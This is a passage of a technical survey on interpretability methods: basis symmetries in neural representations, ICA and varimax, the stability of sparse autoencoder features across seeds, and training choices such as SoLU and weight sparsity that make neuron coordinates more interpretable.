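Rotation preserves the cosine of the angle between two vectors, but a general invertible map does not. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect by transforming the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers and adjusting the output weights to compensate, which left all the predictions unchanged. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average, and each image kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In a classifier of photographs, the cosines changed by 0.05, and about as many neighbours changed as in the digit classifier.

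Language models have the same freedom just before the output. Let λ be the final activation vector after normalisation and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y, so the token's logit is λᵀγ(y). For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ leaves every logit unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting a constant vector from every γ(y) also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits equally. The model's predictions therefore do not determine the angle between, for example, the direction from "king" to "queen" and the direction from "king" to the French "roi".

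Park, Choe and Veitch proposed to settle the matter by choosing an inner product that makes certain concepts perpendicular. These are concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language. They call it the *causal inner product*, and researchers usually estimate it as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. If these vectors are multiplied by A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and

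(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The result is the same in all equivalent versions of the model. Using this inner product amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors and then measuring ordinary angles.

#### Testing the causal inner product

The proposal has some practical support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that features learned from the unembedding matrix without whitening had no coherent meaning. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to compare concepts across languages.

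Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening helps to transfer a concept from one language to another. They compared ordinary *Procrustes alignment*, which finds the orthogonal matrix that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another, with a version that first whitened each language's vectors using the covariance of that language's unembedding vectors.

A control experiment kept the eigenvalues of each covariance matrix but replaced its eigenvectors with a random orthogonal set. The resulting inner product stretches the space by the same amounts as the original, but in random directions.

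Whitening with the real matrices beat ordinary alignment in 50.3 per cent of comparisons across 17 models and four language pairs, compared with 51.0 per cent for the randomised matrices. Both raised cosine similarity by about 0.001 on average, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.95). The real directions therefore gave no advantage in this task. But whitening barely helped with either set of matrices, so the experiment provides little evidence about why it helps.

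It may also have used the wrong form of the inner product. Activations and unembedding vectors transform in opposite ways, just as steering vectors and probe weights do. Differences between unembedding vectors should be multiplied by Σ^(−1/2), and differences between activations by Σ^(1/2). Acharya and colleagues describe their concept vectors as differences between final-layer activations, but their formula multiplies them by Σ^(−1/2). If the transfer test used these vectors, its result is weak evidence about the original proposal.

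### Comparing whole representations

Measures that compare two networks also differ in which changes of basis affect them. Let X be a matrix of one network's activations, with one row per input and columns centred on zero. *Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the two networks' matrices of inner products between inputs, XXᵀ. Rotating the activations by an orthogonal matrix Q replaces X with XQ and leaves this matrix the same, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. A general matrix A gives XAAᵀXᵀ, so stretching the space can change the score.

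*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) instead finds the weighted sums of each network's coordinates that correlate most strongly. Like an unpenalised probe, it can compensate for any invertible map. Cain describes both CCA and CKA as relatively stable under such maps, but only CCA is strictly unaffected by them.

Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after the best rotation. Unit matching, which de Varda and colleagues used, pairs single coordinates by their correlation. Of these four measures, only unit matching can detect whether two networks share their axes.

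The table assumes each method reaches its best solution. For methods that produce a vector, "no effect" means the vector transforms along with the activations.

| Tool | Transformations with no effect on the result | Does rotation matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty, if one solution is best | Any invertible map | No |
| Ridge probe | Rotation | No |
| Ridge probe after standardising | Reordering, sign flips and rescaling of single coordinates | Yes |
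| Ridge probe after whitening | Any invertible map | No |
| L1 probe | Reordering and sign flips | Yes |
| Best unpenalised probe on k neurons | Reordering, sign flips and rescaling of single coordinates | Yes |
| Difference of means, added as a steering vector | Any invertible map | No |
| Removing a direction from the activations | Rotation and overall rescaling | No |
| Distributed alignment search | Rotation and overall rescaling | No |
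| Cosine similarity | Rotation and overall rescaling | No |
| Causal inner product | Any invertible map, with the matching change to the unembedding | No |
| CCA | Any invertible map of either network | No |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall rescaling of either network | No |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation of either network; overall rescaling too, if both are first scaled to the same size | No |
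| Unit matching by absolute correlation | Reordering, sign flips and rescaling of single coordinates | Yes |

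## How can meaningful directions be found without trusting the coordinates?

A probe finds a direction using labels, and distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis about what the network computes. Without either, a researcher needs some other way to distinguish one direction from another. The distribution of activation values along each direction can provide this, as can the network's weights. Lengths and angles can't, because rotation preserves them.

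### Separating independent sources

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) treats the observed data x as a linear mixture As of statistically independent sources s, where the matrix A and the sources are both unknown. Its classic use is to separate mixed signals recorded by several sensors. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that whitening the data first simplifies the problem by making the mixing matrix orthogonal, leaving only the right rotation to find.

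With Gaussian sources, this is impossible. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, show why. If n independent Gaussian sources have mean 0 and variance 1, and an orthogonal matrix U mixes them, the density of the data is

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖Uᵀx‖²/2) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖x‖²/2).

U has disappeared from the formula, so no amount of data could reveal it. The cloud of points looks the same from every angle.

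Only Gaussian sources have this problem. By Maxwell's theorem, independent variables must be Gaussian if every rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to order, sign and scale. Once each source is scaled to variance 1, they can only be reordered or have their signs flipped, which leaves the set of axis lines unchanged.

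Two sources with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, show how this works. Each has an excess kurtosis of 3. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if independent sources Z₁ and Z₂ have variance 1 and the weights satisfy w₁² + w₂² = 1, then

kurt(w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂) = w₁⁴ kurt(Z₁) + w₂⁴ kurt(Z₂).

A direction at an angle θ to the first axis has weights cos θ and sin θ, so its excess kurtosis is 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is 3 along the first axis, falls to 1.9 at 30 degrees and 1.5 at 45 degrees, and rises back to 3 along the second axis. The variance is 1 in every direction, so principal component analysis could not distinguish between them.

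The kurtosis here describes how the values along one direction vary across inputs, whereas the test for outlier dimensions measured the spread of the coordinates within a single activation vector.

The contrast between sources and mixtures is much sharper in high dimensions, where most directions look almost Gaussian. An equal mixture of 100 Laplace sources, for example, has an excess kurtosis of only 0.03, because adding many independent variables produces something close to a Gaussian.

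Kurtosis is only one way to detect that a distribution isn't Gaussian, and it can fail. Forré gives the example of a source that equals a or −a with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise 0, which has an excess kurtosis of 0 even though it takes only three values. ICA can still recover such sources in principle, but a search for high kurtosis would miss them.

### The dispute over factor rotation

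Psychologists faced the same problem in factor analysis decades before transformers existed. Factor analysis summarises many measurements, such as answers to exam questions, by a few underlying factors. The data can determine the subspace that the factors span without determining the axes within it. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that under a Gaussian model every rotation of the factors fits equally well. Textbooks still repeat the objection that rotated factors cannot mean anything, but practitioners kept rotating them because the results were easier to interpret.

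Their most popular method is *varimax*, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. Let U be a matrix with one row per observation and perpendicular columns of length 1, such as principal components. Varimax looks for the orthogonal matrix R that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of UR. The sum of the squared entries is the same for every R, so the method favours a few large entries over many moderate ones.

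Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that practitioners were right to use varimax. They prove that principal component analysis followed by varimax can recover independent factors whose kurtosis is above 3, and show that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time meets this condition. A feature that is active on 1 per cent of inputs, always with strength 1, has a kurtosis of about 98. Sparse features are therefore among the easiest to find with this method.

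Rohe and Zeng applied the method to a table recording which words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. When they plotted pairs of principal components against each other, the points formed streaks running out from the centre at various angles. After varimax, the streaks lay along the axes.

Recovering the factors becomes harder as their distribution approaches a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), when the kurtosis is close to 3, halving its distance from 3 roughly quadruples the sample size known to be sufficient for recovery.

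### Why independence is not enough for nonlinear models

These results assume that the data are a linear mixture of the sources. If the mixture can be any nonlinear function, independence is no longer enough to identify the sources, even when they are far from Gaussian.

Suppose two independent sources are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. We can stretch the scale of each one so that it becomes Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and then reverse the stretching. The result is again two independent uniform variables, but each now depends on both original sources. We therefore can't determine from the distribution of the data which pair is the original.

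In a *disentangled* representation, each learned coordinate follows a single source. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that when there are two or more independent sources, such a representation can't be learned from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 models, trained on seven image datasets with six methods designed for disentanglement. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there was no apparent way to identify the good models without labels.

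The search can still succeed despite the theorem if real data has structure that a method can use. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe nonlinear versions of ICA that succeed by using the order of observations in time or an additional observed variable. Interpretability researchers usually assume instead that the network represents features as directions and that few features are active at once. If either assumption is false for some feature, a method built on both may return directions that look reasonable but do not correspond to that feature.

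### More features than axes

Basic ICA and varimax return at most n directions in an n-dimensional space. This is too few if the network uses superposition, because it then represents more than n features in that space.

In a small network, for example, Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, with neighboring features 72 degrees apart. The plane's two axes are perpendicular however it is rotated, but no two of the features are, so at most one feature can lie on an axis at a time. Even when there are fewer features than dimensions, no rotation can put them all on axes unless their directions are all perpendicular.

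Researchers look for a *dictionary*, a list of directions that can outnumber the dimensions, and describe each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries. Using only a few entries is essential. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts this with principal component analysis, whose loss does not change if one rotates the dictionary and the weights together. Such a rotation generally turns a few large weights into many small ones, so requiring sparse weights can rule it out.

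*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes the point with a linear autoencoder whose dictionary W has perpendicular columns of length 1. The autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector h as WWᵀh. Replacing W with WQ, for any orthogonal Q of the right size, gives

WQ(WQ)ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh.

Rotating the directions a method finds, and adjusting their weights to match, can change every direction without changing the reconstruction of any input. Low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the method has found the right directions. A linear probe on all the weights cannot detect the rotation either, but a probe limited to a few weights can.

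### Sparse autoencoders and rotation

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns such a dictionary together with a quick way to compute the weights, which researchers call *latents*. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a language model, an encoder turns the activation vector x into latents f, and a decoder turns them back into an estimate x̂:

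f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty, scaled by the constant λ, that pushes most latents to zero.

Now rotate the activations, replacing x with Qx, and rotate the dictionary to match by replacing W_d with QW_d, b_d with Qb_d and W_e with W_eQᵀ. The latents become

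ReLU(W_eQᵀ(Qx − Qb_d) + b_e) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e) = f.

The latents f have not changed. The reconstruction becomes QW_d f + Qb_d = Qx̂, and its error is ‖Qx − Qx̂‖ = ‖x − x̂‖, as before. Every SAE for the original activations therefore has a counterpart for the rotated ones with the same latents and the same loss, so the objective does not depend on the native basis.

The latents themselves cannot be rotated in this way, because ReLU and the L1 penalty act on each of them separately. Reordering them changes nothing, and the rule that each direction has length 1 prevents rescaling. An SAE thus replaces the native axes with new axes that its own architecture privileges. Newer designs do the same, including the popular *TopK* SAE, which drops the L1 penalty and instead sets all but the k largest latents to zero.

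The training procedure can still make the result depend on the native basis:

- **The optimizer.** Bricken and colleagues trained with Adam, which scales each weight's update separately and is therefore not equivariant.
- **The starting weights.** Independent Gaussian weights have no preferred orientation, but weights drawn uniformly from a fixed interval fill a cube whose corners point in particular directions.
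- **The scaling of the data.** Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation changes which errors count most. Dividing every coordinate by the same number does not depend on the axes.

Whether to scale each coordinate before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) matters most when the residual stream has outlier dimensions. A single outlier coordinate can account for a third of the total variance, so an SAE trained on unscaled data can greatly reduce its loss by reconstructing that coordinate accurately. Scaling each coordinate removes this effect but makes the loss depend on the native axes again.

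One could measure the combined effect by training SAEs on rotated activations, rotating their dictionaries back and comparing them with SAEs trained on the original activations. The comparison needs a baseline, because SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds also differ.

### SAE features compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. The architecture privileges the axes of this space, so the features might have turned out to be individual neurons.

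Their best-known example is a feature that responds to Arabic script. This script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which its activation is above 5. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

No single neuron matched the Arabic feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction had coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, compared with about 12 for a random direction in 512 dimensions. The feature was therefore somewhat more concentrated than a random direction, but still spread across a group of neurons.

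The researchers chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to define, so the feature is not typical. But it shows that a clear and causally relevant direction can be practically invisible to anyone who examines neurons one at a time. SAE features are not always the more compact description, though, since Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of SAE features.

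Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different seed and fitted a new SAE to it. One of the new features had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature. They took such matches as a sign that features exist beyond individual models.

### Do different seeds give the same features?

If SAE features are a property of the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

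Since the order of latents is arbitrary, they paired the latents so that the average cosine similarity between partners was as high as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. In a larger SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

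Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in another SAE responded to short pieces of longer words.

SAEs trained from different seeds agree less as their dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8 per cent of directions matched across seeds in SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, which may have contributed to the drop, since Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents reduced the overlap. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that often fewer than half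 of the features remain the same, and it recommends that researchers report stability along with reconstruction error.

#### What distinguishes the features that return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any direction in that SAE had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, features reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About half of the features were *stable*, meaning that they reappeared at least 95 per cent of the time, and about a tenth were *unstable*, reappearing at most 5 per cent of the time.

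The type of SAE made a large difference. In the table, JumpReLU is a version of ReLU with a learned threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
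| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older L1 design was the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. This may help explain why Bricken and colleagues, who used it, found such a close match for their Arabic feature. At a similar number of active latents, the L1 design reconstructs the activations less accurately than TopK. But the second and third rows have nearly the same accuracy, and the L1 version is still more stable, so poorer reconstruction does not fully explain the difference in stability.

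Unstable features mattered less to the network. Removing a set of stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number roughly made up for unstable features being active less often. Automatic explanations of unstable features also more often described fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of explanations of stable features.

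#### A smaller rotation problem inside the dictionary

Although the unstable features differed from one SAE to the next, they spanned largely the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region of activation space but use different directions within it. This is a smaller version of the factor analysts' problem of choosing axes within a subspace.

They tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the structure of the plane better than the individual directions. When many features share few dimensions, different sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well.

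This shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real SAEs. The region in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane: its effective dimension is around 60 per cent of the stream's 768 dimensions. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens, by which point it had almost stopped falling.

A control with a randomly initialised GPT-2, which had learned nothing, gives the stability measure some support. Very few features were stable across SAEs trained on this network, yet automatic explanations of its features could still score highly. A convincing description is therefore weaker evidence for a feature than finding the same feature again when the SAE is trained with another seed.

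#### When agreement is guaranteed

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which independently trained SAEs must agree. Their standard is the same as in ICA once the scale is fixed: the dictionaries and latents should match up to a signed permutation. The most important condition is that dictionary directions which are active together must be close to perpendicular, so that

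(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ, where D is the dictionary and z is any set of weights on the directions active for two typical inputs. The features must also occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The remaining disagreement then shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well while using different directions for the same input. They found a milder version of this in Pythia-160M. Two TopK SAEs had dictionaries with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 after matching, but only about 23 of the 40 latents active at a time coincided, an intersection over union of 0.40. A description such as "this input activates feature 12" is therefore less reproducible than one would expect from the list of features.

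On artificial data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, an SAE with a more powerful encoder raised the overlap of active latents to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same design reached only 0.375, below the ordinary TopK SAE. A simpler change, letting latents be negative, raised the overlap there to 0.631. Nelson and colleagues attribute the more powerful encoder's low overlap on Pythia-160M to the difficulty of training it, since it had the lowest reconstruction error of any version.

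Some apparent agreement between runs comes from shared starting weights. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that a shared start, rather than the design itself, produced the stability reported for *Archetypal* SAEs, which other researchers had proposed as a more stable design. Every run began with the same dictionary, computed deterministically from the data, so the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training began. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training procedure significantly raised the agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B, so instability depends at least partly on the training method.

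### Directions that the weights define

The weights provide another way to choose directions. The unembedding matrix has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and these vectors rotate with the residual stream. Finding them requires no statistical search or labels, because the token each one promotes is already known.

#### The prediction direction

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses the vector of the token the model currently predicts as a reference direction. If the model is about to output "Paris", the reference is the vector for "Paris". Guda calls this a privileged anchor. Unlike a privileged basis, it is a single direction that changes with the prediction.

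Guda removes the component along this direction from the stream vectors for a set of prompts, then sorts the remaining directions into three groups by how much the vectors vary along them. The first group contains the most variable directions, at most 12, the second contains the next most variable, and the third contains the rest. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the first group stayed small however wide the stream was.

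Guda also found that the prediction direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation and regards this as striking, but nearly perpendicular directions are normal in high dimensions. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from any single axis and about 87 degrees from a 12-dimensional subspace. The measured angles therefore do not show that models separate their predictions from the main variation.

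To see what each group does, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within it at every step while the model wrote a continuation. Rotating the first group made the text diverge from the original after 1.17 tokens on average. Rotating the second group made it diverge after several tokens, and rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace made it diverge after about 23.

The first group contains the most variable directions by construction, so rotating it moves the stream vector much further than rotating a random subspace does. The effect may therefore have little to do with the prediction direction. Rotating an equal number of ordinary principal components would be a fairer comparison.

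Guda did make such a comparison for a geometric measure, the ratio between the distance to each prompt's nearest neighbours and the average distance between prompts. This ratio rises from the first group to the last. Ordinary principal components reproduced about 80 per cent of the rise on the simplest prompts but only 46 per cent on the most diverse ones. Using the prediction as a reference therefore adds something there, though the reason is unclear.

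#### Searching for directions that stand out in the vocabulary

Avrahamy and colleagues split one neuron into several vocabulary channels with a method called ROTATE, which combines the kurtosis measure used in ICA with directions from the unembedding. It needs only the model's weights, not text. They first checked that kurtosis was a sensible guide, using neurons from two language models that earlier work had found to each promote a single concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons' scores over the vocabulary was higher than that of 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95 per cent in the other.

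For a neuron with weight vector w, the method works as follows:

1. It multiplies w by an orthogonal matrix R to get a new direction v = Rw, and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary from v and the unembedding.
2. It adjusts R by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v), where z is the list of token scores. The first term rewards a few tokens that stand out, and the rest keeps v close to the original weights.
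3. It saves v as a channel, hides the tokens that stood out most and starts again from w. Avrahamy and colleagues repeat this 50 times for each weight vector.

The matrix has the form R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², where h is a learned vector. This is strictly a reflection, since its determinant is −1. One reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so the method searches for individual directions instead of a complete new set of axes. It can therefore find more channels than a rotated basis could contain, and they need not be perpendicular.

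Rotating the residual stream and the weights together would rotate the channels too, but it would not change the token scores. The method deliberately depends on one set of axes, the list of tokens, because the model's designers fixed the meaning of each of these axes in advance.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels by having a language model describe each one and write examples that matched the description, along with neutral examples. A channel passed if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the neutral ones did.

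| Directions | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE features closest to the neuron's weights | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE's lead is probably due in part to the task, which was to describe single neurons. ROTATE does this directly, while the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream and the researchers had to adapt them. High kurtosis was also not enough on its own. FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm that extracts high-kurtosis directions one after another, did no better than chance on Gemma 2.

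ROTATE found the same channels from different random starting points, unlike many of the SAEs. Its problem is much narrower, since it looks for one direction near a given vector and compares it with a fixed vocabulary. Relying on that vocabulary also means the method will miss a direction that matters to the network but does not favour any small group of tokens, because such a direction has low kurtosis. The gains over the random baseline were largest in the middle and late layers, where the weights line up best with the vocabulary.

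## Can training make the coordinates meaningful?

In an ordinary transformer, residual coordinates are at best slightly more meaningful than random directions, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If symmetry is the reason, changing how strongly a network favours its axes should change how well concepts line up with them. Researchers have tried both removing the favoured axes and strengthening them.

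### Removing the favoured axes

The activation functions in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* moved the favoured axes to new directions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, removed them altogether. Ordinary tanh acts on each coordinate separately, but Bird's *isotropic* version changes only the length of the vector:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

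A rotation R preserves length, so the isotropic tanh, f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖, satisfies f(Rx) = tanh(‖x‖) · Rx/‖x‖ = Rf(x). Later weights can therefore undo any rotation, as they can in the residual stream. Ordinary tanh and the isotropic version agree along the axes, where both map (2, 0) to (0.96, 0), but they differ elsewhere. For example, ordinary tanh maps (2, 2) to (0.96, 0.96), while the isotropic version maps it to (0.70, 0.70).

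Bird trained networks to compress and reconstruct small photographs, five with each function and otherwise identical. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered in narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them. With isotropic tanh, they stayed spread out. Bird also counted how often an activation vector lay close to a plane containing two of the axes. During training, this count rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh and stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. Two versions of leaky ReLU showed a similar contrast. Deeper isotropic networks formed some clusters, but not along the axes.

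The elementwise function therefore causes activations to cluster around the axes, at least in these small networks, but the clusters do not necessarily correspond to concepts.

Isotropic networks also show that simple wiring can exist without meaningful units. In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, Bird (2026) considers a network with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃. Like any matrix, W₂ can be written as RΛSᵀ, where R and S are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. Rotating before or after an activation function gives the same result, so one can replace W₁ with SᵀW₁, W₂ with Λ and W₃ with W₃R, and rotate the biases to match, without changing the function the network computes. Each unit in one hidden layer then connects to just one unit in the next, although the calculation uses no information about the data or its concepts. In a deep network, the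 same method works on every other matrix and removes almost half of the weights.

### Making neurons compete

An early attempt to strengthen the neuron axes came from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the usual activation function in MLP blocks with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x),

which multiplies each coordinate by its share of the softmax. Large coordinates suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The function also penalises signals that are spread over many neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, and a rotation can turn one into the other. SoLU leaves the first almost unchanged but shrinks the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its length.

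In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60 per cent of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller, but adding a LayerNorm after it restored the performance and kept the gain in interpretability.

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that the LayerNorm worked partly by bringing superposition back. LayerNorm gives the same output for a vector and any positive multiple of it, so it cancels the division inside the softmax:

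LN(x ⊙ softmax(x)) = LN(x ⊙ exp(x)).

Researchers inspect activations recorded before the LayerNorm, where a feature spread over many neurons can look faint and still reach the rest of the network at full strength. They also report experimental evidence of this. Some features became clearer, while others probably became harder to find.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) enforce the competition strictly in *Sparse Transformer*. Their small language model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP block and sets all but the eight most active to exactly zero, a value LayerNorm cannot restore. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to sort 20 new examples into active and inactive ones. The score is the accuracy of this sorting, and guessing would give 0.5.

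| Model | Neurons per MLP block | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192, of which 8 active | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

Extra width therefore explains only a small part of the gain. But the test may favour the sparse model because its neurons are active on about one token in a thousand on average. Telling a rare event from its absence is probably easier than describing a neuron that is active much of the time.

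### Limiting the number of connections

These methods act on neurons but not on the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrain both by limiting the number of non-zero weights (the L0 norm). In their sparsest models, developed at OpenAI and trained on Python code, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

Like the L1 penalty on a probe, this limit depends on the axes. Suppose a neuron takes input from four of 2,048 residual coordinates. After a random rotation of the stream, it needs 2,048 non-zero weights instead of four to compute the same thing. Similarly, if three neurons write a concept to the stream and five others read it, they need eight weights in total when the concept lies along one coordinate, but 800 when it is spread over 100. The limit also discourages the network from using several neurons for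 a concept when one would do, because every extra neuron needs its own connections.

Under this argument, two concepts can still share a coordinate. Widening the network helps reduce this sharing, since it adds coordinates without adding non-zero weights. In the experiments, widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits simpler.

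Gao and colleagues update the weights with a version of Adam and then set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. They start with a dense network and keep fewer and fewer entries over roughly the first half of training. They use RMSNorm because LayerNorm's mean subtraction would make zeros in the stream nonzero.

Besides the weight limit, these models have another feature that favours the axes. Before each block processes the normalised stream vector, the network sets all but the largest quarter of the vector's coordinates to zero, which directly removes the stream's rotational symmetry. The weight limit still seems to have its own effect, because the kurtosis of the final stream vectors rose as the limit tightened in models of the same size.

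#### Finding a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. Its nodes are neurons, channels inside attention heads, and the points where a block reads or writes one residual coordinate, and its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes.

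The search gives every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, for every token and prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. A switch has no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

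In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark. Through them, residual coordinate 985 becomes positive for either kind of mark, and coordinate 460 becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses coordinate 985 for its keys and coordinate 460 for its values. Its query is practically constant, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
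3. The head copies the type of mark to residual coordinate 83, and the output weights turn a positive value into a closing double mark and a negative one into a single mark.

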